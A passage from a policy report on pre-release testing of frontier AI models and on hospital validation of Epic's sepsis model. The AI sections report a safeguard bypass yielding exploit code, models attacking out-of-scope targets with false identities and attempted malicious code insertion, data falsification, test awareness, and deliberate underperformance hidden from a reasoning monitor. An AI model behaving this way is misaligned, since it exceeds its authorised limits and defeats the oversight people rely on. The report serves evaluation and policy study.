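Government testing has led developers to improve their safeguards, most clearly when Anthropic and OpenAI strengthened their classifiers after the two institutes found ways to bypass them. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the British institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in frontier models before release.

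To judge how much the tests achieved, outsiders would need to know how serious each vulnerability was, what the developer changed and whether the attack still worked afterwards, as well as how many were found. A developer might fix one jailbreak and leave the underlying weakness in place, and only a second test would reveal this. NIST says only in general terms that its agreements help to drive "voluntary product improvements".

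Improving a safeguard is also much easier for a developer than delaying a launch. OpenAI itself decided to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra in September, saying, among other reasons, that the model was not good enough at staying within its authorised limits, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). It released the next version less than two months later.

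The American government has intervened more forcefully outside the voluntary scheme. The Congressional Research Service refers to the administration "requiring Anthropic to suspend access" to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* cites a Bloomberg report that the government had blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. Both may describe the same action. Either way, they show that the government can restrict a model even though the June order gives it no veto.

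### Washington's request to test first

In September 2026, the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give their newest models to the British institute until American agencies had tested them. Politico reported the request, and a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg.

A senior American official said the government wanted to review the models and secure American systems before sharing the models with partners, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. So besides testing the models, agencies want time to repair any flaws the models can find in government networks before anyone else gets access. Britain also wants to protect its own networks, which is one reason it matters whether it gets access before or after others.

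Anthropic had already withheld Claude Mythos 5.1 from the institute, saying the model was available only to a set of American organisations. De Zoete acknowledged this in a letter to a parliamentary committee. He added that the institute still had early access to some of the world's most capable models.

The British government lobbied to change the policy. On 12 October, its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute would again be able to test leading models before release. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports that he credited a recent summit with King Charles III for helping to bring together ministers and technology executives.

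Narayan said the institute was already testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express's *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. He did not name them all, so his announcement left open whether the institute would get Mythos 5.1. Asked how long the access would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

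The December results show that the institute still had access to OpenAI's models after the dispute, since it had a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without the usual safeguards. They don't show when the institute got the model or whether American agencies had to finish testing it first.

Which government tests first matters because time before launch is short. If the American agencies use their full 30 days and the British institute then needs several weeks, either the developer delays the launch or the institute tests the model while partners already have it. If the institute has to wait until the public launch, it may get only the commercial product, with its safeguards in place.

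The two institutes could instead test at the same time. In 2024, the American institute planned to work with its British counterpart on the feedback it gave OpenAI and Anthropic. Testing at the same time would still give the American government 30 days to protect its own systems, although the British government would learn about a dangerous model's abilities just as early. For safety testing, it makes little sense to exclude the British institute, which has the larger budget, when its findings would be most useful.

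### What government testers are good for

| | Review under the June order | American centre (CAISSI) | British institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main subject | Cyber capabilities | Cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons | Wider research, including cyberattacks, safeguards and persuasion |
| Access before release | Voluntary, up to 30 days before partners | Voluntary agreements with five developers | Voluntary agreements; briefly subject to American review first |
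| Money | No new funding in the order | $10 million a year | About $80 million a year |
| Publication | No duty to publish | Reports on leading models halted | Publishes many results |

Governments should test what only they can judge, such as whether a model reveals classified facts about weapons. They can also use the results to repair their own networks or warn companies, even if the developer changes nothing.

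Government testers take no fee from the developer, but they are not fully independent of it. Without a legal right to the model, they depend on the developer's goodwill for access, much as METR does. The American government also wants to use these models. Three days after signing the June order, Trump told national security agencies to work with companies to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff. An agency waiting to use a powerful model may be reluctant to delay its release.

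The voluntary American scheme also gives developers little protection from the government. Davis Wright Tremaine warns that officials could use the review to impose "soft mandates" or extract concessions. A company may feel unable to refuse a government that buys its products and can restrict its exports. A law could set rules for when the government may delay a release, what evidence it needs, and how the developer can appeal, but the June order sets none.

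These reviews also don't cover most of the harms that ordinary users may face. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice told the Associated Press that treating model safety as a national security matter overshadows risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights. A model could pass every cyber and weapons test and still give bad medical advice or worsen a user's distress. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, told the same reporter that there was no standard process even for testing an agent that books flights. An agent may book the right flight but make a serious mistake along the way, so testers have to examine every step.

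A $10 million centre can't reasonably be expected to test for all of this. A small government team does the most good if it concentrates on classified subjects and rechecks some of the work of independent evaluators, who can test more widely. The government could publish which version of a model it examined, how long it had, and whether the developer released the model before fixing the problems the government found. This would let the public judge the reviews without revealing the secret tests.

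## Selected organisations first: Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra

A developer may give a new model to a few organisations it chooses before releasing it to the public. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and OpenAI did it with GPT-6 Astra in September. Both companies were mainly worried about cyberattacks. Anthropic never released Mythos Preview to the public, while OpenAI released Astra publicly after only a few days but limited the model's strongest cyber functions to a small group.

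### Project Glasswing

In Anthropic's tests, Mythos Preview found zero-days (flaws unknown to a program's makers) in major operating systems and web browsers. It also wrote working exploits (code that uses a flaw to break in) without human help. Anthropic says this is why it released the model only to a small number of partners, for cyber defence. According to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*, Anthropic said at the time that AI models could now outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws.

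Anthropic announced the partnership, Project Glasswing, on 7 April. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists the launch partners as Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. Roughly 50 organisations had access at the start. Anthropic also committed up to $100 million in credits for using the model, according to Quartz (2026).

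thezvi, in *Claude Mythos*, argues that selling the model to anyone with a credit card would have given attackers "a cornucopia of zero-day exploits" for nearly all software. OpenAI had held back GPT-2 as a general precaution, but Anthropic already had working exploits.

Anthropic was less sure about the model's other abilities. Mythos Preview did so well on many of the company's objectively scored tests that they could no longer measure its abilities. Anthropic relied more on trends across models and on staff reports, which it calls "inherently subjective". Late in the process it also discovered oversights that could have led it to underestimate the model, though the small release limited the damage such a mistake could do.

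On 2 June, Anthropic extended the partnership to about 150 more organisations. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the first partners had by then found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity.

### Fable 5 goes public, disappears and returns

A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released a stronger model in two configurations, Claude Fable 5 for the public and Claude Mythos 5 for Glasswing partners. Both have the same weights, but Fable 5 has classifiers that look for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. When a classifier triggers in Anthropic's apps, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. The public therefore didn't get the cyber abilities that Anthropic gave its partners.

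Anthropic ran most of the tests for this release, but outsiders checked some of its conclusions. METR's results were consistent with Anthropic's view that the model remained well below Anthropic's own engineers at AI research. The British institute tested the model's cyber abilities and tried to get around its safeguards. Anthropic also invited outsiders to report weaknesses through a bug bounty. It concluded that breaking the cyber safeguards was extremely difficult, though not impossible.

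Anthropic's judgement on biological weapons was much closer. The company treats the model as able to significantly help people with basic technical training make known weapons. It decided that the model did not reach the next threshold, which concerns new weapons that could do far more damage than past catastrophes, but called this a much less clear judgement than for earlier models. It also said that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic wrote the threshold, ran the evaluation and decided whether the model had reached it.

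On 12 June, three days after the launch, the American government imposed export controls on both configurations. The order barred foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, from using them, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 is back after US shutdown it called 'a misunderstanding'*. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both for everyone.

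The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers prompted the model to identify several software vulnerabilities, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) disputes that the bypass was dangerous. The company found that weaker models, including GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tried could write the same exploit, even the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. If so, the bypass gave attackers nothing they couldn't already get elsewhere. But the comparison covers only the flaws in Amazon's report, and Anthropic had an obvious interest in the result.

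Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier, which it says blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. But the classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. The American testing centre examined the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. The government approved Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

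On the day the controls ended, Anthropic promised the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, staff to help the testers, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks, and computing power for joint research. Anthropic describes these as its own commitments, some based on earlier work with the government, and not as conditions for Fable 5's return. Its main product had just been offline for 19 days, so it had a strong reason to offer them whether or not anyone demanded them.

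The dispute also showed that nobody had an agreed way to say how bad a jailbreak is. Anthropic is now drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The draft has four criteria:

- how much the jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do
- how many kinds of attack it works for
- how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack
- how easily someone can find or obtain the technique

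By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score very low on the first. A shared scale would have made the June dispute between the government and Anthropic more precise, although they could still have disagreed about the scores.

The law firm Steptoe advised companies that use AI not to let anything critical depend on a single model, because a government order had just removed one without notice.

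| Date in 2026 | Who had the model | Who had tested it by then | Time available | Evidence for the decision | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Anthropic's staff (Mythos Preview) | Anthropic | 24 hours for the alignment review | Behaviour of an early version | Anthropic |
| 7 April | About 50 partners | Anthropic and outside groups, including government bodies | Six weeks of staff use | Zero-day exploits for operating systems and browsers | Anthropic |
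| 2 June | About 150 more organisations, in stages | The same groups; the first partners had also used it | Eight weeks of partner use | Over 10,000 serious flaws found; talks with partners, software maintainers and the government | Anthropic |
| 9 June | The public (Fable 5) and partners (Mythos 5) | Anthropic, METR, the British institute and bug hunters | Nine weeks after partners got the earlier model | Capability tests and attempts to break the safeguards | Anthropic |
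| 12 June | No customers | Amazon's researchers as well | Three days after launch | Amazon's report of a bypass | The American government restricted access; Anthropic suspended it for all |
| 26 June to 1 July | Some American organisations (Mythos 5), then the public (Fable 5) | The American centre as well | About two weeks | Review of Amazon's report; tests of the new classifier | The American government, then Anthropic |

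### Astra from the August hold to the September launch

On 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, then still in development. Under its Preparedness Framework, a model is Critical if, without human help, it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, important systems, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

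OpenAI announced the finding the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It paused all internal work with Astra that did not yet meet its stricter security requirements. A White House official said OpenAI had voluntarily told the government that it planned to delay the release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

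OpenAI then tested Astra for more than three weeks. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can exploit known flaws in the engine that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser. But some of its answers may have been memorised in training. In one task, it failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then recalled a different one from 2024 and used that to break in. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 newer flaws, on which Astra did much better than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also used two zero-days (previously unknown flaws) that nobody had planted.

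OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced on 1 September that Astra was the first model to meet the Critical threshold. The most important evidence came from two laboratory attacks on real, widely used software, which OpenAI's experts supervised without giving hints. In the first, Astra took 29 hours to break out of a browser's protections. The experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the usual security features, so they asked Astra to attack the official version, and it succeeded after another 12 hours. In the second, Astra took full control of a well-protected operating system within 12 hours.

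Two days later, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. The framework allows the release of a model classified as Critical if the safeguards reduce the risk enough. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that the Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation and the company's leadership then decided that the safeguards were sufficient. The first customers were a limited set of organisations. In its launch announcement, OpenAI promised access over the following days to paying ChatGPT users, businesses and software developers.

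OpenAI offered the most advanced cyber functions first to a small group of testers. Other vetted defenders would get some of them later through a programme called Daybreak Blue. In OpenAI's tests, the ordinary version of Astra completed 2.4% of requests to write an exploit that proves a flaw is real, compared with 92% under Daybreak Blue. Daybreak Blue still limits what Astra will do, and Astra fully completed only 3.5% of a separate set of advanced cyber requests under it.

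| Date in 2026 | Who had the model | Who had tested it by then | Time available | Evidence for the decision | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August | OpenAI's staff, for work that met the new security requirements | OpenAI | A few days of new tests | Internal tests and expert opinion | OpenAI |
| 1 September | OpenAI's staff and testers | OpenAI; outside results appeared on 3 September | Over three weeks after the first warning | Exploits for a browser and an operating system | OpenAI |
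| 3 September | A limited set of organisations | OpenAI, the British institute, Apollo and several private testers | Four weeks after the first warning; three days for Apollo | Tests of capabilities, behaviour and safeguards | OpenAI's leadership, after its Safety Advisory Group's recommendation |
| The following days | Paying ChatGPT users and businesses | The same testers | A few more days | The same evidence | OpenAI's leadership |
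| From launch, in phases | A small group of testers, then Daybreak Blue members, for advanced cyber work | The same testers | No fixed period | Tests of defensive tasks and checks on applicants | OpenAI |

### What OpenAI found and what outsiders found

OpenAI's own tests showed a large improvement in Astra's behaviour. In one test, it gave models extremely hard hacking tasks and placed a tempting but forbidden target nearby, much as in the Hugging Face incident. Without safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the forbidden target in 55% of attempts, while Astra never did. OpenAI also replayed more than 54,000 tasks from its employees' work, and its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of the older model's.

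The British institute simulated a hard hacking task in which Astra seemed to have internet access by accident. In 60 of 499 runs (12%), Astra attacked targets outside the task. For example, it invented false identities and tried to slip malicious code into an open-source project. When the instructions ruled out internet access more clearly, it attacked such targets in only 2 of 500 runs.

Both tests measured whether Astra would stay within its task, but OpenAI's had two specific forbidden targets, while the institute's had a whole simulated internet. Astra often suspected that the institute's internet was fake, so 12% is not an estimate of how often it would attack real projects. The result is still a good reason not to generalise from OpenAI's result of zero, which OpenAI also warns against.

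Apollo Research had access to a nearly finished version of Astra for three days, and to its reasoning for two of them. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But at the highest setting, Astra's reasoning included references to being tested in about half of the samples. Apollo concluded that, given this awareness and the short testing time, the low rate of misbehaviour was not substantial evidence either way.

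Outside testers found less cyber capability in Astra than OpenAI did. The security company Irregular reported that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, up from 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. From these results alone, one could argue that Astra was not yet Critical. OpenAI may have found more because it let Astra work for days with up to 64 helper agents, which few outside testers could match. The developer may therefore be the best judge of how much its model can do, even if outsiders are better placed to notice bad behaviour that the developer did not think to test for.

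Four private red-teaming firms tested Astra's safeguards. They could see which layer of protection had blocked each attempt, but found no jailbreak serious enough to meet OpenAI's criteria. OpenAI's own automated search found new jailbreaks, which the company then worked to block. One part of that search used about 200,000 hours of computing on high-end chips, and the attacking programs could read Astra's reasoning and its secret safety policies.

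SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, found that Astra refused 83% of the requests it should refuse, up from 66% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It answered the other 17%, though some of those answers may have been harmless.

A more basic problem is that Astra can hide its abilities. OpenAI told it to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge without revealing this in its reasoning. A monitor that read the reasoning detected fewer than 11% of the deliberately wrong answers, compared with nearly all of those from GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on launch day, listed monitors' reduced ability to detect misbehaviour among the most important things to know about the release.

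This matters little for the cyber classification, because Astra had already shown enough ability to reach the highest level. It matters more in biology, where OpenAI classed Astra below Critical because it did not reach the threshold on any of four tests. OpenAI has no evidence that Astra held back there, but says it probably could not catch such behaviour reliably.

On 22 September, 19 days after Astra's launch, OpenAI also corrected the model's published scores on a set of health tests because it had set the tests up wrongly. It had already rewritten parts of the section on the model's behaviour to put more emphasis on the limits of its tests.

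### What the first organisations did with the models

Glasswing partners used Mythos Preview mainly to search their own software for flaws. They found more than 10,000 serious flaws in eight weeks, an average of about 200 for each of the first 50 partners, although some surely found far more than others. Somebody then has to confirm each flaw, write a repair and get users to install it, so the number of flaws repaired would be a better measure of how much safer the software became.

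An engineer who uses Mythos Preview to check a browser learns whether it is good at finding flaws and may notice alarming behaviour, but this work is not a safety test of the model. Fable 5's safety depended on new classifiers that stop the public from doing this kind of work, and partners could search code with Mythos Preview for months without learning whether those classifiers were effective.

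Amazon's report, which led to the new classifier, is the clearest case of a partner changing a later release. But Amazon's researchers had tested the safeguards of Fable 5, the public product, and their report had an effect only after the launch. It reached the government within three days. If Anthropic had given a few partners the finished product a week or two early and asked them to break its safeguards, they might have found the bypass before anyone had to shut the model down.

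Astra's first customers had even less chance to influence the public release, which was due only days later. OpenAI learned more from its own staff. It says their use of Astra shaped the safeguards in place at launch, including a monitor that can pause a customer's task if the model seems to be doing something unauthorised. OpenAI had first built a similar monitor for internal use.

### GPT-6.1 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon

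OpenAI did not release its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, even to selected organisations. It had planned an October release, but the Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that the company had shelved the model, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

A limited release would have been a poor answer to this problem. Giving a model only to trustworthy users helps prevent criminal misuse, but it offers much less protection against a model that goes beyond its instructions. A security firm might even be a risky place for such a model, because the model would have powerful tools and access to clients' networks.

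GPT-6 Astra had also gone beyond its task in the British test, so the model OpenAI released and the one it shelved probably differed in degree, and OpenAI itself decided where the limit was. Its decision shows that internal tests can lead a company to stop a release even when it has a date in mind, but outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI applied the same standard to both models.

Google's approach was closer to Anthropic's. It announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September with restricted access at first, according to Business Today. The British institute was testing the model by 12 October, possibly while the first organisations were already using it. If so, the restriction gave the testers more time before wider release but did not protect the first users.

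### Who gains from an early release

Defenders had Mythos Preview for nine weeks before the public got Fable 5. Their head start was longer than that because Fable 5 blocks the most useful cyber functions, but it would last only until another developer released a similar model. By September, OpenAI had a model that could break into a protected browser on its own.

A good argument for starting with very large companies is that their repairs help more people. When Apple, Microsoft or the maintainers of Linux repair a flaw, everyone who uses their software benefits, whereas a small company that repairs its own website mainly protects itself. The argument is weaker for a partner such as JPMorganChase, whose repairs to its own systems mostly help the bank and its customers.

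But published repairs also help attackers, who can study what changed and work out how to attack anyone who has not yet installed the update. ExploitBench essentially measures this ability, since it gives the model a description of the flaw and the repair. Organisations that update slowly, as many small ones do, are unlikely to be among the partners and could be in more danger after a wave of repairs than before it.

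The developer alone decides who gets this advantage, and its interests can affect the choice. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell Anthropic's models through their cloud services, and Google is also a direct competitor. Anthropic did not necessarily choose them unfairly, because any sensible list of organisations responsible for important software would include all three. Fairness is harder to judge for smaller organisations. A hospital supplier or a water company that applies and gets no reply cannot tell whether it failed a security check or was considered less important.

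Restricted access may also last a long time. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page still describes the previous version, Mythos 5.1, as available only to a few vetted organisations. It would help to publish the selection criteria, give rejected applicants a right to know the reasons, and reserve places for operators of essential services. Credits make the model cheaper for small organisations, but these organisations also need skilled people to check what it finds.

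Developers learn very little about harm to consumers from early use by such organisations. Anthropic moved its tests of user wellbeing to an appendix of the Mythos Preview system card because they mattered less for a model with so few users. When it tested the model behind Fable 5 for general release, it found that some responses about suicide and self-harm had become worse and that parts of child safety needed improvement. Organisations that spent weeks searching code for flaws would not have found either problem.

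Anthropic says it largely dealt with these problems by changing the standing instructions in its own app, and that it is working on a training fix for later models. The new instructions would not automatically protect people who use Fable 5 through another company's product.

OpenAI tested Astra in long conversations with simulated users in distress, and also tested how well it followed the rules for teenagers. Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on both tests. The company built the tests from difficult cases and says the scores do not measure how often failures happen in ordinary use. Consumers got the model days after the first organisations did, which left hardly any time to check the simulations against real conversations.

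## Organisations that test what they buy: prediction models in hospitals

When a hospital buys an AI system, the developer has usually already tested it on patients at other hospitals. The results may not apply to the buyer, whose patients may be sicker and whose staff may order tests at different times. To find out whether they apply, the hospital needs local validation, a test of the system on its own data and in its own setting.

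The best-documented case is a program that predicts sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that can make organs fail. The program is far simpler than Mythos Preview or Astra. Its maker, Epic Systems, supplies electronic health record software to a large share of American hospitals.

### The Epic sepsis model at Michigan Medicine

About one in three people who die in an American hospital has sepsis. Early treatment saves lives, but sepsis is often hard for doctors to recognise as it develops. In 2018, Epic released a model that uses health records to calculate a sepsis risk score for each patient every 15 minutes. Staff get an alert when the score reaches a threshold. By 2021, hundreds of hospitals were using the model, although there was little independent evidence of how well it worked.

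In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's sepsis prediction model at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's hospital system. They used data from 27,697 patients, who had 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019. The main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the researchers found 0.63.

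Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, and the model missed 1,709 of them, or 67%. It also raised alerts for 6,971 patients, 18% of the total. Only 12% of them had sepsis, so staff would have had to check about eight patients to find one case. Doctors were already treating most of the cases it caught, and only 183 were patients who had not received antibiotics in time, or one for every 38 patients with an alert.

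Epic and the researchers had measured different things. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* quotes Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, who explained that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its start to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model can do well on such a test by detecting signs that a doctor already suspects sepsis. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the one that federal health agencies use, and excluded scores from after a clinician had intervened. Singh said Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition was not the one that matters to patients.

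A later study supported this explanation. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that the model did no better than chance when it used only data from before patients had received tests or treatment for sepsis.

Epic replied in 2021 that the Michigan analysis lacked the "validation, analysis, and tuning that organizations need to do before deployment" (quoted in Tech Brew, 2021). This is good advice, but it also means Epic did not consider its own tests enough to make the model ready for use, so a hospital that switched the model on based on Epic's figures alone would have skipped a necessary step.

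Michigan's result also may not apply to other hospitals. In a study of more than 800,000 patient visits at nine hospitals, the model performed worse at those where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. The researchers suggested that such models may be most useful in hospitals with less severely ill patients.

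An inaccurate model may still help if its alerts reach someone who can act on them. At MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland, researchers ran a randomised trial in the emergency department that sent alerts to both clinicians and pharmacists. Siwicki reports in *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research* that patients got antibiotics sooner and had better outcomes. So a hospital needs to test its response to the alerts as well as their accuracy.

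### The second version

Epic began developing a new model in February 2021, four months before the Michigan study appeared, and released it in 2022. Epic switched to Sepsis-3, an international definition that requires signs of both infection and organ failure, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*. The new model combines many small decision trees, whereas the old one was a single formula with fixed weights. Hospitals can also train the new model on data from their own past patients. STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* reports that Epic now recommends doing this before clinical use, and calls the advice a major shift.

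*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on the same patients at four health systems, including Michigan and MetroHealth. All four had trained the new model locally. The new model did better at every site, with an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. Epic's own figures for the new model were similar, at 0.83 to 0.86.

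Two hospital groups in the Boston area ran the new model in "silent mode", in which it calculates scores but does not show them to clinicians. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) tested a locally trained version at Mass General Brigham before the hospital group decided whether to use it (*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*). Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested the standard version, without local training, at Tufts Medicine (*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, a preprint).

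| Test | Version | Visits or stays | AUC | Sepsis cases caught | Patients with an alert who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wong, Otles and colleagues | First | 38,455 | 0.63 | 33% | 12% |
| Wong, Currey and colleagues | Second, trained locally | 227,091 | 0.82–0.92 | 60% (fixed for comparison) | 13–26% |
| Dutta and colleagues | Second, trained locally | 198,494 | 0.89 | 82% | 11% |
| Tuttle and colleagues | Second, standard | 31,951 | 0.86 | 62% | 14.5% |

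The second version catches many more cases, but most of its alerts are still false because sepsis is rare. At Michigan, about 41 of every 1,000 patients in the 2026 analysis had sepsis. A threshold that catches 60% of those cases finds about 25 of the 41, but it also raises an alert for 17% of the other 959 patients, or about 163 people. As a result, only 13% of the patients with an alert have sepsis.

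The right threshold depends on the hospital, so Epic could not have chosen one that worked equally well everywhere. To catch 60% of cases, Michigan had to set the alert at a score of 14, while Emory Healthcare in Atlanta could set it at 37. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have missed many more patients.

Results also depend on local routines. The new model can't give a reliable score in a patient's first hour without a blood count, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour before the result was available. At Michigan, this removed 30% of the sepsis cases. Counting those cases as missed lowers the share the model caught there from 60% to about 42%. A hospital with a faster laboratory would have fewer cases to exclude.

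A model can also have a good overall score but perform poorly for the patients most at risk. At Mass General Brigham, 68% of visits ended with the patient going home from the emergency department, and hardly any of these patients had sepsis. They were easy to classify and raised the overall AUC to 0.89. Among patients admitted to hospital from the emergency department, the AUC was 0.75.

The Tufts researchers found an even larger gap when they stopped using one score per hospital stay. That usual method takes the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis began for patients who developed it, and the highest score of the whole stay for everyone else. But a nurse who gets an alert does not know whether sepsis is eight hours away. When the researchers checked throughout each stay whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.62, and there were about 24 false alerts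 for every true one.

Hospitals often mute a patient's alerts for some hours after the first one, which Wong, Currey and colleagues recommend to reduce the burden on staff. But in the Tufts data, muting lowered the AUC further to 0.53, probably because an early false alert silenced a later one that would have been right. Tufts had not trained the model on its own patients. Mass General Brigham had, and a similar analysis there without muting gave an AUC of 0.84. Even so, the Tufts result is a good reason to test the alert settings together with the model.

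Silent testing also prevents a model's alerts from affecting the data used to judge it. An alert may lead a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and Sepsis-3 uses those orders to identify a suspected infection, so the alert can make the model's prediction look correct. The four health systems in the larger study could not avoid this risk by testing silently, because their staff already depended on sepsis alerts. They found no significant rise in recorded sepsis, which makes a large effect of this kind less likely. Their study did not examine whether the new version saves lives.

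Many hospitals have not switched to the second version. Epic reported in August 2025 that 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used it, while more than 100 organisations still used the first. TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* describes a review of 22 studies of Epic's prediction tools, in which the sepsis model had an average AUC of 0.65. Epic objected that most of the studies covered first-generation models. That is a fair defence of its current product, but it gives little reassurance to patients in hospitals that still use the old one.

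### How many hospitals test

Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues reported in Health Affairs in 2025 that 65% of American hospitals used predictive models. Of these, 61% had checked the models for accuracy on their own data and 44% for bias, according to Healthcare Dive. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports that hospitals tested more often if they built their own models rather than getting them from their health record supplier, had high profit margins, or belonged to larger systems.

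Federal figures for 2024 look much better, but they include hospitals that had tested only a few of their models. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI. Of those, 82% had evaluated at least some of their models for accuracy and 74% for bias.

| Users of predictive AI that evaluated all or most of their models | 2023 | 2024 |
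|---|---|---|
| For accuracy | 63% | 71% |
| For bias | 44% | 57% |
| After installation | Not asked | 58% |

The 2023 figures are close to those in Health Affairs, so the two accounts probably differ mainly in whether they include hospitals that tested only some models. Testing has become more common, but in 2024 more than four in ten hospitals using models still had not checked most of them for bias.

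The hospitals also reported these figures themselves, usually through the chief information officer, and only about half of them responded. Another 15% did not know whether their hospital had evaluated its models for accuracy, and 21% did not know whether it had evaluated them for bias. Hospitals that answered yes could have run a six-month silent trial or taken a quick look at some past records.

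Small and isolated hospitals are less likely to use predictive AI. In 2024, 86% of hospitals in larger systems used it, compared with 37% of independent hospitals. The share was 50% among critical access hospitals, which are mostly small and remote. Hospitals that use AI without testing it may lack the money, technical staff or financial incentive to test it, or may not think testing is required, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says*.

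Hospitals are also adopting generative AI quickly. In 2024, 31.5% of US hospitals used it within their health records and another 24.7% planned to within a year, according to *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025* (Becker's Hospital Review). In a 2026 survey, 68% of health systems had adopted tools for clinical note-taking, according to *Health system AI adoption surges in 2026 with execs reporting increased ROI* (Fierce Healthcare).

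Note-taking tools need a different test. The hospital eventually learns which patients had sepsis, but nothing in the record will show that a note left out an allergy the patient mentioned, so someone has to compare a sample of notes with recordings of the visits. If one note in 1,000 has a serious omission, a sample of 300 notes has only a 26% chance of including one, according to the detection formula.

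### Who is responsible

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medical devices, including some software. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempted some software that supports clinicians' decisions from this review. One condition is that the software does not analyse medical images, according to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026). A program that reads X-rays therefore counts as a device, while one that calculates a patient's risk from health records may not.

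Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight* points out that Epic's first sepsis model did not need FDA review and that nobody had a formal system for monitoring it across hospitals. This helps explain why the most important early evidence of its problems came from researchers at a hospital that used it.

The FDA revised its guidance in January 2026, but it is still not entirely clear whether sepsis alerts count as medical devices. The agency removed most of the language that automatically treated software for time-critical decisions as a device, though at least one such passage remains, according to the National Law Review. The CITI Program, which trains researchers in regulation, lists sepsis alerts among the functions that the FDA still treats as devices.

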